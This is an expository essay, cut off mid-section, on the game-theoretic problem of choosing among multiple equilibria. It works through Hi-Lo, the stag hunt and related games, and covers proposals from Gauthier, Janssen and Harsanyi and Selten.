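# Group Rationality and the Choice Among Multiple Equilibria

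## The question and the games that raise it

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what other people choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. Many games have several equilibria, which raises the question of which one the players will reach and which one they should aim at. Economists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. The problem is most puzzling when one equilibrium is better for everybody than all the others, because the answer looks obvious but does not follow from the theory's usual assumptions.

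The simplest example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two people choose Hi or Lo at the same time, without talking. If both choose Hi, each gets 2; if both choose Lo, each gets 1; if they choose differently, both get nothing. In this table and later ones, one player picks a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff comes first.

| Hi-Lo | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

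According to Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the game and Michael Bacharach gave it its present name in the mid-1990s. Relying on experiments by Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, they report that virtually everyone who plays it chooses Hi. Most people who hear the rules would find any other choice strange. The game theorists Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, shared this intuition. Nothing seemed more obvious to them than that rational, self-seeking players should play for the outcome worth 2 to each, but they added that the pair of choices worth 1 to each is "a perfectly good equilibrium". Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, write that such games still puzzle the people who analyse them, though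 they are perhaps trivial to play.

The same structure is easy to find outside the laboratory. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two friends want to meet at a party, but neither can know which of two parties the other will pick. One party is better, but each friend will go home if the other isn't there.

### The basic terms

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In games where everyone moves once, it is the option the player picks. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, including any sympathy or spite the player feels. Experimenters can't observe payoffs in this sense. They pay participants money and have to assume that the amounts match what the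 participants want. Karpus and Gold (2016) point out this difficulty in *Team Reasoning*.

A player's best reply is the strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In Hi-Lo, the best reply to Hi is Hi, which yields 2 instead of 0, and the best reply to Lo is Lo, which yields 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Both (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are therefore Nash equilibria. The two mismatched combinations are not, since either player could gain by switching to match the other.

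Game theorists also normally assume that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A player is rational if she maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs.

These assumptions explain why Nash equilibrium is so central. Suppose that exactly one combination of strategies is the rational way to play a game. Each player, knowing that the others are rational, can then work out what they will do. If the combination were not an equilibrium, at least one player would not be making a best reply to choices she could foresee, so she would not be rational. The combination must therefore be an equilibrium. Gold and Colman trace this indirect argument to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the field.

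The argument assumes that there is a uniquely rational way to play and concludes that this must be an equilibrium. It does not show that rational players will play any given equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, it would rule out (Hi, Lo) as the rational solution but would not favor either of the two equilibria, (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo).

(Hi, Hi) seems to stand out because it is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't involve this comparison between whole outcomes. It requires only that each player's choice be a best reply, which is at least as good as that player's other options while the other player's choice stays fixed.

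### The third equilibrium of Hi-Lo

Hi-Lo has two equilibria, and a third if the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a plan to pick each option with a certain probability, as when someone rolls a die to decide between rock, paper and scissors. Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. His theorem sets no upper limit on the number of equilibria. The background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2005), which went to Schelling and Robert Aumann, describes Nash's result as having set the stage for Schelling's work.

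To find the mixed equilibrium, let *p* be the probability that the co-player chooses Hi. Choosing Hi then gives an expected payoff of 2*p*, since it pays 2 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Choosing Lo gives 1 − *p*. A player is willing to randomise only if the two options are equally good:

2*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/3.

If *p* is above 1/3, the only best reply is Hi, and if it is below 1/3, the only best reply is Lo. So the game has exactly three equilibria. In two of them, both players choose the same option for certain. In the third, which Karpus and Gold mention in a note, each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3 and Lo with probability 2/3.

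The third equilibrium is bad for both players. They meet on Hi one time in nine, meet on Lo four times in nine, and miss each other the other four times. Each player's expected payoff is 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3, which is less than they would get by settling on Lo. The equilibrium is also peculiar as advice, because each player's probabilities must leave the *other* player indifferent between Hi and Lo, so raising the payoff from (Hi, Hi) makes players less likely to choose Hi. If (Hi, Hi) paid 10 instead of 2, the equilibrium probability of Hi would fall from 1/3 to 1/11. The equilibrium is fragile too, since a player who thinks the other will choose Hi with a probability even slightly above 1/3 should stop randomising and choose Hi. It still meets the definition of a Nash equilibrium as fully as (Hi, Hi) does, though hardly anyone would recommend it.

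### Three more games

Hi-Lo has a best outcome, and the only obstacle to reaching it is that the players must match their choices. Three other games each change some part of this setup.

In a pure coordination game, the players gain by matching their choices, and every way of matching has the same payoffs. Bardsley and Ule give the example of two people who each name a side of a coin and share a prize if they name the same one.

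| Pure coordination | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (Heads, Heads) and (Tails, Tails) are equilibria, and neither is payoff-dominant. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, with an expected payoff of 1/2. Even an outsider who wanted only the best for the pair would have no reason based on the payoffs to pick heads over tails, or tails over heads. Any reason to favour heads would have to come from outside the payoff table, such as the custom of saying "heads or tails" in that order.

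The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but can each catch a hare alone. The version below is from Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). C means cooperating to hunt the stag, and D means defecting to hunt a hare.

| Stag hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **D** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A lone hare hunter gets 8, and two hare hunters get 7 each, perhaps because, as Gold and Colman suggest, they may end up chasing the same hare. The best reply to C is C (9 rather than 8), and the best reply to D is D (7 rather than 0). So, as in Hi-Lo, there are two equilibria, (C, C) and (D, D), and one of them, (C, C), is payoff-dominant. But a mismatch hurts both players equally in Hi-Lo, whereas in the stag hunt the player who chose C gets nothing and the one who chose D is hardly worse off than if both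 had hunted the stag.

If the co-player chooses C with probability *q*, then C has an expected payoff of 9*q* and D has one of 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*), which is 7 + *q*. The two are equal when *q* = 7/8, so C is the better choice only if a player is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will choose C. In Hi-Lo, a player needs to be only more than one-third sure that the other will choose Hi for Hi to be the better choice. D is therefore the best reply to a co-player who is equally likely to choose C or D, which is what game theorists mean by calling (D, D) risk-dominant. Someone can choose D in this game without being confused, even though both players would prefer (C, C).

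The fourth game has long been called "battle of the sexes". In the usual story a couple want to spend the evening together, but one would rather go to the ballet and the other to a prize fight. The payoffs are those in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

| Battle of the sexes | Ballet | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ballet** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Again there are two equilibria in which the players match, but now the players rank them differently. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. It gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than even the one who gives way gets at (Ballet, Ballet) or (Fight, Fight). Both want to avoid missing each other, and neither has any interest in deceiving the other about where they are going, but no outcome is best for both.

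Aumann and Sorin capture this last difference by saying that a game has common interests if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair in the table. Hi-Lo, the coin game and the stag hunt have common interests, but the battle of the sexes does not. In the coin game, though, two combinations of choices yield the best pair, so common interests alone don't determine what the players should do.

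The prisoner's dilemma is missing from this list because it has only one equilibrium. As the philosopher Brian Skyrms observes in *The Stag Hunt* (2003), individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas in the stag hunt a player's rational choice depends on what she believes about the other player.

### Will, ought, and ought together

Asking which equilibrium in Hi-Lo is the right one conflates at least three questions. The first is what the players will do. The second is what each player ought to do, given her own aims and what she can reasonably expect of the other. The third is what the group ought to do, meaning which combination of choices it would be best for the players to bring about together.

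Game theorists have often treated the first two as one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines a solution to a game as a prediction of what each player will do, assuming that all of them are rational. This approach fails in Hi-Lo. Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) describes such puzzles as cases where many people play a strategy that is at least arguably rational, but decision theory can neither explain why it is rational nor predict that they will play it.

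But an account that predicts the choice of Hi may not justify it. Suppose that people simply choose the largest number they can see. This would correctly predict Hi without giving a player any reason to choose it. Gold and Colman grant that the choice of payoff-dominant outcomes isn't particularly difficult to explain if one gives up perfect rationality, or common knowledge of it, but they find it strange to have to do so for a choice that looks perfectly sensible.

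The second and third questions can also have different answers. If the row player in Hi-Lo learns that the column player misread the instructions and is about to choose Lo, she ought to choose Lo herself, and get 1 instead of nothing. The best thing for the pair to do would still be to choose (Hi, Hi). These answers are consistent because she holds the column player's choice fixed when answering the second question but not the third. The difficulty is to say whether, and how, the fact that (Hi, Hi) is best for the pair gives either player a reason to choose Hi when she doesn't know what the other will do. In the battle of the sexes even the third question is open, since the payoffs add up to 3 at both of the matching equilibria.

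The link between the second and third questions makes this a problem about group rationality. In *Group Rationality*, the philosopher Husain Sarkar (2009) uses the phrase for a different problem, how scientists should cooperate to form an effective group. He argues that game theory cannot solve that problem.

### Why not sign a contract?

The players should often sign a contract or put somebody in charge, but doing so replaces the original game with a different one.

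Suppose the players of Hi-Lo sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who chooses Lo pays a fine of 2. Lo now yields −2 against Hi and −1 against Lo, while Hi still yields 2 and 0. Hi is better whatever the other player does, so (Hi, Hi) is the only equilibrium left. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect. In the stag hunt, the fine for choosing D would have to be more than 7, because with a smaller one D would still be the best reply to D. In both games, the contract removes the other equilibrium, so best-reply reasoning is enough to select the one that remains, but this gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another in the original game.

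The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes several historical cases with this structure, though they concern soldiers and citizens tempted to desert or cheat, not players who need to match each other's choices. Cortez burned the ships that had brought his small force to Mexico, so his soldiers could not retreat. For most of history, armies executed deserters, which made running away at least as bad for a soldier as staying. Thomas Hobbes wanted a government strong enough to punish anyone who broke a promise. Each of these measures changes either what people can do or what they get for doing it.

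A leader may do the same thing by threats. Or the leader may take over both choices, and then there is no longer a game, only one person making the easy choice of the best of four outcomes. But if a leader who can only make suggestions calls out "Hi", the numbers in the table don't change, and each listener still has to ask whether the other will act on the suggestion.

Choosing a means of enforcement can itself be a coordination problem. The couple in the battle of the sexes could sign a contract for the ballet or one for the fight, and they would disagree about which. When people need a ruler and don't much mind who it is, each does best to back the candidate the others are backing. This new game may well be easier, with more time and more talk, so contracts and governments can still help, but they can't fully explain how people come to choose one equilibrium over another. An unenforceable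 promise doesn't change the game if the payoffs include everything the players care about. (Lo, Lo) is still an equilibrium after the players shake hands on choosing Hi, and part of what a theory of equilibrium selection has to explain is whether the handshake gives either of them a reason to do so.

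## Why individual best-reply reasoning does not settle the choice

A player of Hi-Lo who wants a reason to choose Hi has to find it in what she expects the other player to do. The argument that she can't find one there has four premises:

1. A rational player chooses a best reply to what she expects of the other player.
2. In Hi-Lo, Hi is a best reply only if the other player is at least one-third likely to choose Hi.
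3. The players have nothing to go on except the payoffs and each other's rationality, which are common knowledge.
4. The other player is in exactly the same position.

Suppose Ann is playing with Bob and wants a reason to choose Hi. By the first two premises, she needs a reason to think that Bob is likely enough to choose it. She can't ask him and knows nothing of his habits, so she has to work out what a rational person in his place would do. But Bob will choose Hi only if he thinks Ann is likely enough to choose it, which is what she is trying to decide. She can ask what Bob expects her to expect of him, but that answer is conditional too. However far she goes, she learns only that Hi is right if the other player expects it, never that either player has an unconditional reason to choose it. Gold and Colman call this a vicious circle and find the same one in the stag hunt.

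Despite the regress, Ann should choose Hi if she is confident, for whatever reason, that Bob will. But the same reasoning can support Lo. Ann can expect Bob to choose Lo, expect him to expect Lo from her, and so on indefinitely, without either of them making a mistake at any level.

Oskar Morgenstern described this mutual dependence in 1935, before he and von Neumann founded game theory. In a passage that *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) quotes at the start, he wrote that people's calculations about their own future behaviour depend on what they expect of others, and vice versa. He added that in practice the chain of guesses ends fairly soon. Level-k models, in which players reason only a few steps ahead, start from the same idea. But ending the chain after a few steps doesn't give players a reason to choose Hi.

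### The Footballers' Problem

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, illustrates the difficulty with two football teammates. A has the ball and an opponent is closing in on him. He can pass left or right, and B can run left or right to meet the pass. The chance of a goal is 10 per cent if both choose left, 11 per cent if both choose right, and zero otherwise. They must act at once, with no time to communicate.

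| Footballers' Problem | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 11, 11 |

The day before the match, the coach tells the team that A and B should both play right if this situation comes up. When A asks why, the coach says this gives the team its best chance of scoring. A wants that too, but he points out that right is a good move for him only if B also plays right. The coach reminds him that B is in the room and the advice is for both of them. A replies that the coach hasn't given B a reason to play right either.

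A's replies follow from the four premises, even if they sound obtuse. Sugden says the coach is answering "What should we do?", while A is asking what he should do given his expectations about B. In a real changing room the coach's instruction would probably be enough, because A knows that footballers tend to do what their coach tells them. But the third premise leaves out such facts about footballers.

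The players would face the same problem even if they were unselfish. Sugden notes that the payoffs would be the same whether the players wanted a bonus for winning or cared only about the team. Gold and Colman generalize the point. Suppose each player gives weight λ to her own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so the weighted sum equals the original payoff for any λ, and two perfect altruists would face the same table.

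In 1967 the philosopher David Hodgson used a game with this structure to distinguish two kinds of utilitarianism. An act-utilitarian does whatever will have the best consequences, given what others do. A rule-utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. Many philosophers then thought that the second view was a special case of the first. Hodgson argued that it isn't, because rule-utilitarians would both play right, whereas act-utilitarians would be stuck in the same position as A, even if they all knew that they all wanted only the greatest overall good.

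### Why the indirect argument doesn't run backwards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's indirect argument does not settle the choice among equilibria. It assumes that a game has exactly one rational solution and concludes that this solution must be an equilibrium. But showing that an outcome is an equilibrium does not show that it is the unique solution, and even if we insist that Hi-Lo has a unique solution, all three of its equilibria remain candidates. Choosing among them requires a further claim about rationality, such as the payoff-dominance principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The indirect argument does not support that claim.

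There is also little reason to grant the starting assumption. Thalos objects in *Degrees of Freedom in the Social World* that it simply postulates that every coordination problem has a solution. The coin game shows how strong this assumption is. A theory based only on the payoffs must treat heads and tails alike, so it could single out only the equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly, and then they fail to match half the time.

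Maximising may not settle the choice even when a game has only one equilibrium. Thalos reports a proof by Michael Bacharach that a theory with no principle beyond "Maximize!" fails to yield solutions even for games with a unique Nash equilibrium. This can't be true of all such games, since in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is best whatever the other player does. But the problem does arise in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. A player who expects this of her opponent does equally well with heads, tails or any mixture, so the aim of maximising her payoff gives her no reason to choose the equilibrium mixture over the alternatives.

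### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Common knowledge of rationality leads players to rationalizable strategies, not to a particular equilibrium. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced the concept of rationalizability in 1984. Their method is to remove every strategy that no belief could justify, then every strategy that no belief about the remaining strategies could justify, and so on until there is nothing left to remove.

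In a two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some belief exactly when it is not strictly dominated. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, gives the player more whatever the other player does. (This is a different idea from payoff dominance, which compares equilibria.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with this game, in which Ann picks the row and Bob the column:

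| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always gets more from Left than from Right, so a rational Bob won't choose Right. Ann's only reason to choose Bottom was the 4 she would get if Bob chose Right. If she knows that Bob is rational, she can rule this out, and then Bottom is worse for her than Top or Middle. After that, neither player can rule out anything more, because Top and Left are best replies to each other, and so are Middle and Centre. Four of the nine possible outcomes remain, and they form another coordination problem.

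In Hi-Lo, eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so neither is dominated and all four outcomes survive, including the mismatches. Ann may choose Hi because she is sure that Bob will choose Hi, and sure that he is sure of the same about her, and so on. Bob may choose Lo because he holds the corresponding beliefs about Lo. Both are rational, each believes that the other is, and this holds at every level, yet they end up with nothing. They fail to coordinate because their beliefs about each other are false, which common knowledge of rationality doesn't prevent.

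### What players must know to reach an equilibrium

It seems natural, then, to assume that the players' beliefs are also correct. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out how much players need to know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. Their simplest result is almost true by definition. If each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are rational, or that the others know anything.

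The main results concern players who are unsure what the others will do. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she assigns to the others' choices. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know each other to be rational and know each other's conjectures, where knowing something means assigning it probability 1. Suppose Bob thinks Ann might choose Hi. He knows her conjecture and knows that she is rational, so Hi must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same holds for every choice that either player thinks the other might make, so the conjectures form an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one.

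Games with three or more players need stronger conditions, because two players might disagree about what a third will do. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that any differences in their probabilities come only from differences in their information.

None of these conditions favours (Hi, Hi). They hold just as well when both players are certain of Lo, or when each thinks the other has a one-third chance of choosing Hi. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate their simplest result with the payoffs of Hi-Lo and two players at the worse equilibrium, each correctly certain that the other will choose Lo. But the row player thinks there is an even chance that the column player gives equal odds to her choosing Hi and Lo. If he does, he ought to choose Hi, which would give him an expected payoff of 1 rather than 1/2, yet she is certain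 that he will choose Lo. She therefore thinks there is an even chance that he is irrational, but this does not affect her choice. So common knowledge of rationality is not necessary for equilibrium, and the mismatch between Ann and Bob shows that it is not sufficient either.

Aumann and Brandenburger do not present their conditions as advice. They describe their approach as "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what", and they grant that knowing what others will do is a strong assumption. They suggest how a player might learn another's conjecture. A car buyer may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her.

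The example makes sense only because there is a long record of other customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have asked where correct beliefs could come from when people choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choices. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* raises a similar doubt about people who are playing a game for the first time, with few or no precedents. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* also finds this way of justifying Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory, because of doubts about the common prior and other assumptions. The usual defence is that history, evolution or a shared culture supplies the beliefs. This may well be true, especially in coordination games, but then the history selects the equilibrium, and two people with a different history would be just as rational in choosing Lo.

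### Equilibrium without knowledge of rationality

*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) replaces these assumptions about knowledge with two conditions on ways of sorting each player's options into plausible and implausible ones, both in the whole game and in every smaller game that results from deleting options. Rationality requires that all of a player's plausible options be best replies to the same belief. This is stricter than rationalizability, which lets a different belief justify each option. Inheritance requires that plausible options remain plausible when implausible ones are deleted.

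In Hi-Lo these conditions rule out the case where only Hi is plausible for Ann and only Lo is plausible for Bob. If we delete Bob's implausible option, he is left with Lo alone, and by inheritance Hi should still be plausible for Ann. But her only best reply to Lo is Lo, so this violates rationality. Removing unjustifiable strategies did not rule out the corresponding mismatch.

Three ways of sorting the options into plausible and implausible meet the conditions. For both players, either only Hi is plausible, only Lo is, or both are. Both can be plausible because a player who thinks there is a one-third chance that the other will choose Hi is indifferent between the two options. These three cases correspond to the three equilibria of Hi-Lo. Brandl and Brandt use the game as an example of why the conditions can't in general pick out a single solution, and they leave the choice among the equilibria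 to convention.

The result is much stronger when there are fewer equilibria to choose from. Almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, have a unique equilibrium in the whole game and in each of the smaller ones. The two conditions then determine exactly which options the players may use, though not how often they should use each. Brandl and Brandt's result requires players to know less about each other's rationality, but it does not help settle the choice between equilibria in Hi-Lo.

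### Treating the other player as a coin toss

There is a tempting way to cut the regress short. If Ann has no more reason to expect Hi from Bob than Lo, perhaps she should treat the two as equally likely. This is the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason. Her expected payoffs are then

Hi: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

Lo: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

so she should choose Hi. In the Footballers' Problem, the same reasoning favours right by 5.5 to 5.

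Gold and Colman reply that if the argument is valid, Bob can anticipate that Ann will choose Hi, and his best reply is to choose Hi himself. He will therefore choose Hi with certainty, which contradicts the assumption that he is equally likely to choose either option. Hi may still be the right choice, but Ann can't justify it by an argument that would give her a reason to reject its premise.

A defender might answer that Ann is entitled to her uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that other people's acts are, like chance events and natural disasters, just facts about an uncertain world. If so, Ann can think Bob is 50 per cent likely to choose Hi, just as she can think rain is 50 per cent likely. This is consistent with common knowledge of rationality, because both of Bob's options are rationalizable. She might think he is equally likely to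 be a rational person who expects her to choose Hi or one who expects her to choose Lo.

This seems right, but it keeps the belief in even odds only by giving up the principle that rationality requires them. The contradiction arises only if rationality *requires* even odds, so that Ann can count on Bob to follow the same argument. If rationality merely permits even odds, it also permits Ann to think Bob only 25 per cent likely to choose Hi. Lo is then the better choice for her, with an expected payoff of 3/4 against 1/2 for Hi.

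Another reply treats the even odds as a starting point. Ann begins with a probability of 1/2 that Bob will choose Hi, finds that Hi is better for her, realises that Bob will find the same, and raises the probability to 1. Hi is now even better, so she can drop the assumption of even odds and still choose Hi. Brian Skyrms has developed a systematic theory of this kind, in which players revise their initial probabilities until they settle. Thalos objects that the players would need to have such initial probabilities, and that both these and the rule for revising them would have to be common knowledge. The result also depends on where the players start. The reasoning takes them to Hi if both are known to start above 1/3, but to Lo if both are known to start below it, so the defender still has to explain why they should start at 1/2.

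Even odds also give worse results in other games. In the stag hunt they give hunting hare a higher expected payoff than hunting stag, 7.5 against 4.5, and further revision confirms this choice. In the coin game they give no reason to prefer any option. The method works in Hi-Lo because it finds the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in that game also happens to be payoff-dominant.

Sometimes revision overturns the first answer altogether. Brandl and Brandt give a zero-sum game in which the numbers are what the column player pays the row player:

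| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | −2 |

At even odds, the row player prefers Top, which brings in 1.5 on average rather than 1. The column player prefers Right, which costs him nothing on average, while Left costs 2.5. But Right was attractive only because the row player might have chosen Bottom. Once the column player realises she will choose Top, he should switch to Left and pay 1 instead of 2. So a conclusion reached by assuming even odds does not always hold without that assumption.

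A more promising defence is to question whether the players have nothing to go on but the payoffs and each other's rationality. If Ann thought that Bob would see her choice before making his own, there would be no regress. She could choose Hi, knowing that a rational Bob would then do the same. *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* examines what happens when players are unsure whether their moves will be observed. In a class of games that includes coordination games with a unique efficient equilibrium, rationality and common belief in rationality then generically lead to the efficient outcome. This comes closer to deriving Hi from individual rationality than assuming even odds does. But it requires giving up the common knowledge that neither player sees the other's choice before choosing, and players who have that knowledge still face the regress.

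## Adding a principle of selection to individual rationality

The regress shows that best-reply reasoning is incomplete, not that it is mistaken. Best-reply reasoning allows a player of Hi-Lo to choose either option, so an extra principle could select Hi without ever requiring her to act against her own interests. Anyone who wants to keep the individual as the agent can add such a principle without changing the rest of the theory.

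Game theorists have already made one addition of this kind. The aim of maximising one's own payoff implies nothing about what other people are like, yet in the standard theory Ann may assume that Bob is rational and that he assumes the same of her. Janssen (2001), in *On the Principle of Coordination*, points out that this assumption already goes beyond individual rationality, and that game theorists accept it so readily that they hardly ever justify it. If Ann may assume that Bob reasons as she does, it seems a small step to assume that he also sees that (Hi, Hi) is better for both of them. The addition is also modest because a principle that only chooses among equilibria never recommends cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and doesn't require anybody to think of the group as having aims of its own.

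### Gauthier's principle of coordination

In 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a principle of selection that he called the principle of coordination. It applies when exactly one outcome is both optimal and the best equilibrium. An outcome is optimal if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. According to Gauthier, if the players take one another to be rational and see the situation in the same way, it is rational for each to do her part in the best equilibrium.

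Gauthier was replying to Hodgson's argument about utilitarians. As Sugden recounts, he accepted that act-utilitarians with no other principle would be stuck in Hi-Lo. But he argued that Hodgson had shown only that their principle sometimes fails to single out an action, not that it is inconsistent, and he saw no reason why they should not supplement it. He thought his own supplement was in the spirit of act-utilitarianism, because each person still considers only the consequences of actions and tries to maximise utility. Sugden agrees that the addition is formally consistent. Gauthier's principle discards an equilibrium only when there is a better one, so it never leaves the players without a solution.

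Sugden objects that the principle tells the players, in the plural, how to act if *they* are to maximise utility. Gauthier could answer that Ann maximises utility by following it, given that Bob will follow it too, but Ann had no grounds for expecting that he would. Sugden compares the argument to an imaginary authoritative book that game theorists sometimes invoke, which recommends a strategy to each player of every game and certifies that rationality requires it, without giving the reasons. By the indirect argument, any such book would have to recommend an equilibrium in Hi-Lo. But somebody could write a book that recommends Lo to both players, and anyone who knew that the other player trusted it would be right to choose Lo. Gauthier has to show that the book recommending Hi is the authoritative one. He can say that (Hi, Hi) is better for both players, but the footballer in Sugden's changing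 room already knew which outcome was better for both.

### Janssen's plans

Janssen tries to derive a version of the principle from premises about one player's reasoning. His first axiom says that each player forms a plan for the whole game, specifying what both players may choose and what each expects of the other. His second says that every choice in the plan must be a best reply to the expectations in the plan. "We both choose Lo, each expecting Lo" satisfies the second axiom, and so does the corresponding plan for Hi.

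The third axiom adds the principle of selection. Roughly, a player must give up a plan if some other plan that passes the test is certain to give both players at least as much as the first plan could give them at best. In Hi-Lo, the Hi plan guarantees each player 2, whereas every other plan allows an outcome worth 1 or nothing, so only the Hi plan survives. Ann and Bob each reach it alone, and they coordinate without thinking of themselves as a team. Janssen proves that the same thing happens in every game, including the stag hunt, in which one outcome gives each player strictly more than any other outcome does.

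To justify the third axiom, Janssen imagines a conversation after the game between Olga, who followed it, and Soren, who didn't. Olga says she understands that Soren cares only about his own payoff, but doesn't understand why he sacrificed both their payoffs. Soren apologises and admits that a different plan would have been in his own interest too. Players who foresee such a conversation and want to avoid apologising will adopt the axiom.

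But Soren gives in too easily. He could say that he expected Olga to choose Lo, and that given this expectation he sacrificed nothing. Olga would then have to explain why he should have expected Hi, which is the original problem. The dislike of apologising doesn't help much either. Suppose Soren has to apologise if he chooses Lo and Olga chooses Hi, and this lowers his payoff from 0 to −*k*. If Olga chooses Lo, he still gets 1 from Lo and nothing from Hi, so (Lo, Lo) remains an equilibrium however large *k* is. If the players had to apologise for choosing Lo even when both had done so, and minded this by more than 1 point, Hi would be the better choice whatever the other did. But the apology would then be changing the game, like the fine in an enforceable contract.

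Janssen anticipates the charge that he has assumed coordination instead of explaining it. He replies that his axioms don't guarantee coordination in general. In the coin game they allow Ann to plan on heads and Bob to plan on tails, and they don't solve the battle of the sexes. He also gives a game with only one equilibrium in which they rule out nothing. This shows that he hasn't assumed that players always match, but it doesn't answer a narrower form of the charge. The third axiom has Ann compare whole combinations of choices, including Bob's choice, which she does not control, and discard the ones that are worse for both. A sceptic who doubts that this comparison gives her a reason to choose Hi will doubt the axiom too. Janssen agrees that the principle doesn't follow from individual rationality alone. He does show that one can state the missing premise without mentioning group preferences,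 and he shows exactly what follows from it.

### Harsanyi and Selten's general theory

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten set out to select exactly one equilibrium as the solution of every noncooperative game, meaning every game in which the players have no outside means of enforcing agreements. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, traces their theory to three postulates. The solution must be unique, it must be self-enforcing, and it can depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the context in which the game arises.

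A drawback of the postulates is that they require a symmetric solution in a symmetric game. The players of the coin game must therefore randomise evenly, even if they share a custom that would have helped them match. Van Damme notes that the theory also prescribes the mixed equilibrium in the battle of the sexes, even though it is bad for both players.

The procedure for finding the solution allows for a very small chance that players choose any given option by mistake, divides the game into parts that can stand alone, and removes inferior options. It then lists candidate equilibria and compares them by payoff dominance, using risk dominance only where payoff dominance doesn't decide. The solution is therefore (Hi, Hi) in Hi-Lo and (C, C) in the stag hunt.

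Gold and Colman object that a payoff-dominance principle gives no insight into the behaviour it is meant to accommodate, and report that Harsanyi and Selten themselves considered it an unsatisfactory, temporary solution. The principle can also conflict with itself when there are more than two players. In an example from van Damme, a third player, here called Cara, can end the game at once, giving everyone 1. Otherwise Ann and Bob play the game below, where the third number is Cara's payoff.

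| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

There are two equilibrium outcomes. Either Cara ends the game, or she lets the others play and they both choose Left. The second is better for all three, so payoff dominance selects it. But once Cara has let them play, Ann and Bob face a Hi-Lo game in which Right is better for them both, so payoff dominance selects Right. Cara would then get nothing, so if she foresees this she will end the game, and all three will get 1. Harsanyi and Selten were aware of this tension. A principle of doing what is best for everyone has to specify which players it covers, and in this game they change from all three to only Ann and Bob after Cara lets them play.

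### Risk dominance

Risk dominance compares how confident players must be in each other's choices to play their part in each equilibrium. In Aumann's stag hunt, C is the better reply only if the other player chooses C with a probability above 7/8, so (D, D) requires much less confidence than (C, C).

For two-by-two games in general, Harsanyi and Selten use what each player would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium. A player who departs from (C, C) gets 8 instead of 9, a loss of 1. One who departs from (D, D) gets 0 instead of 7, a loss of 7. They multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium:

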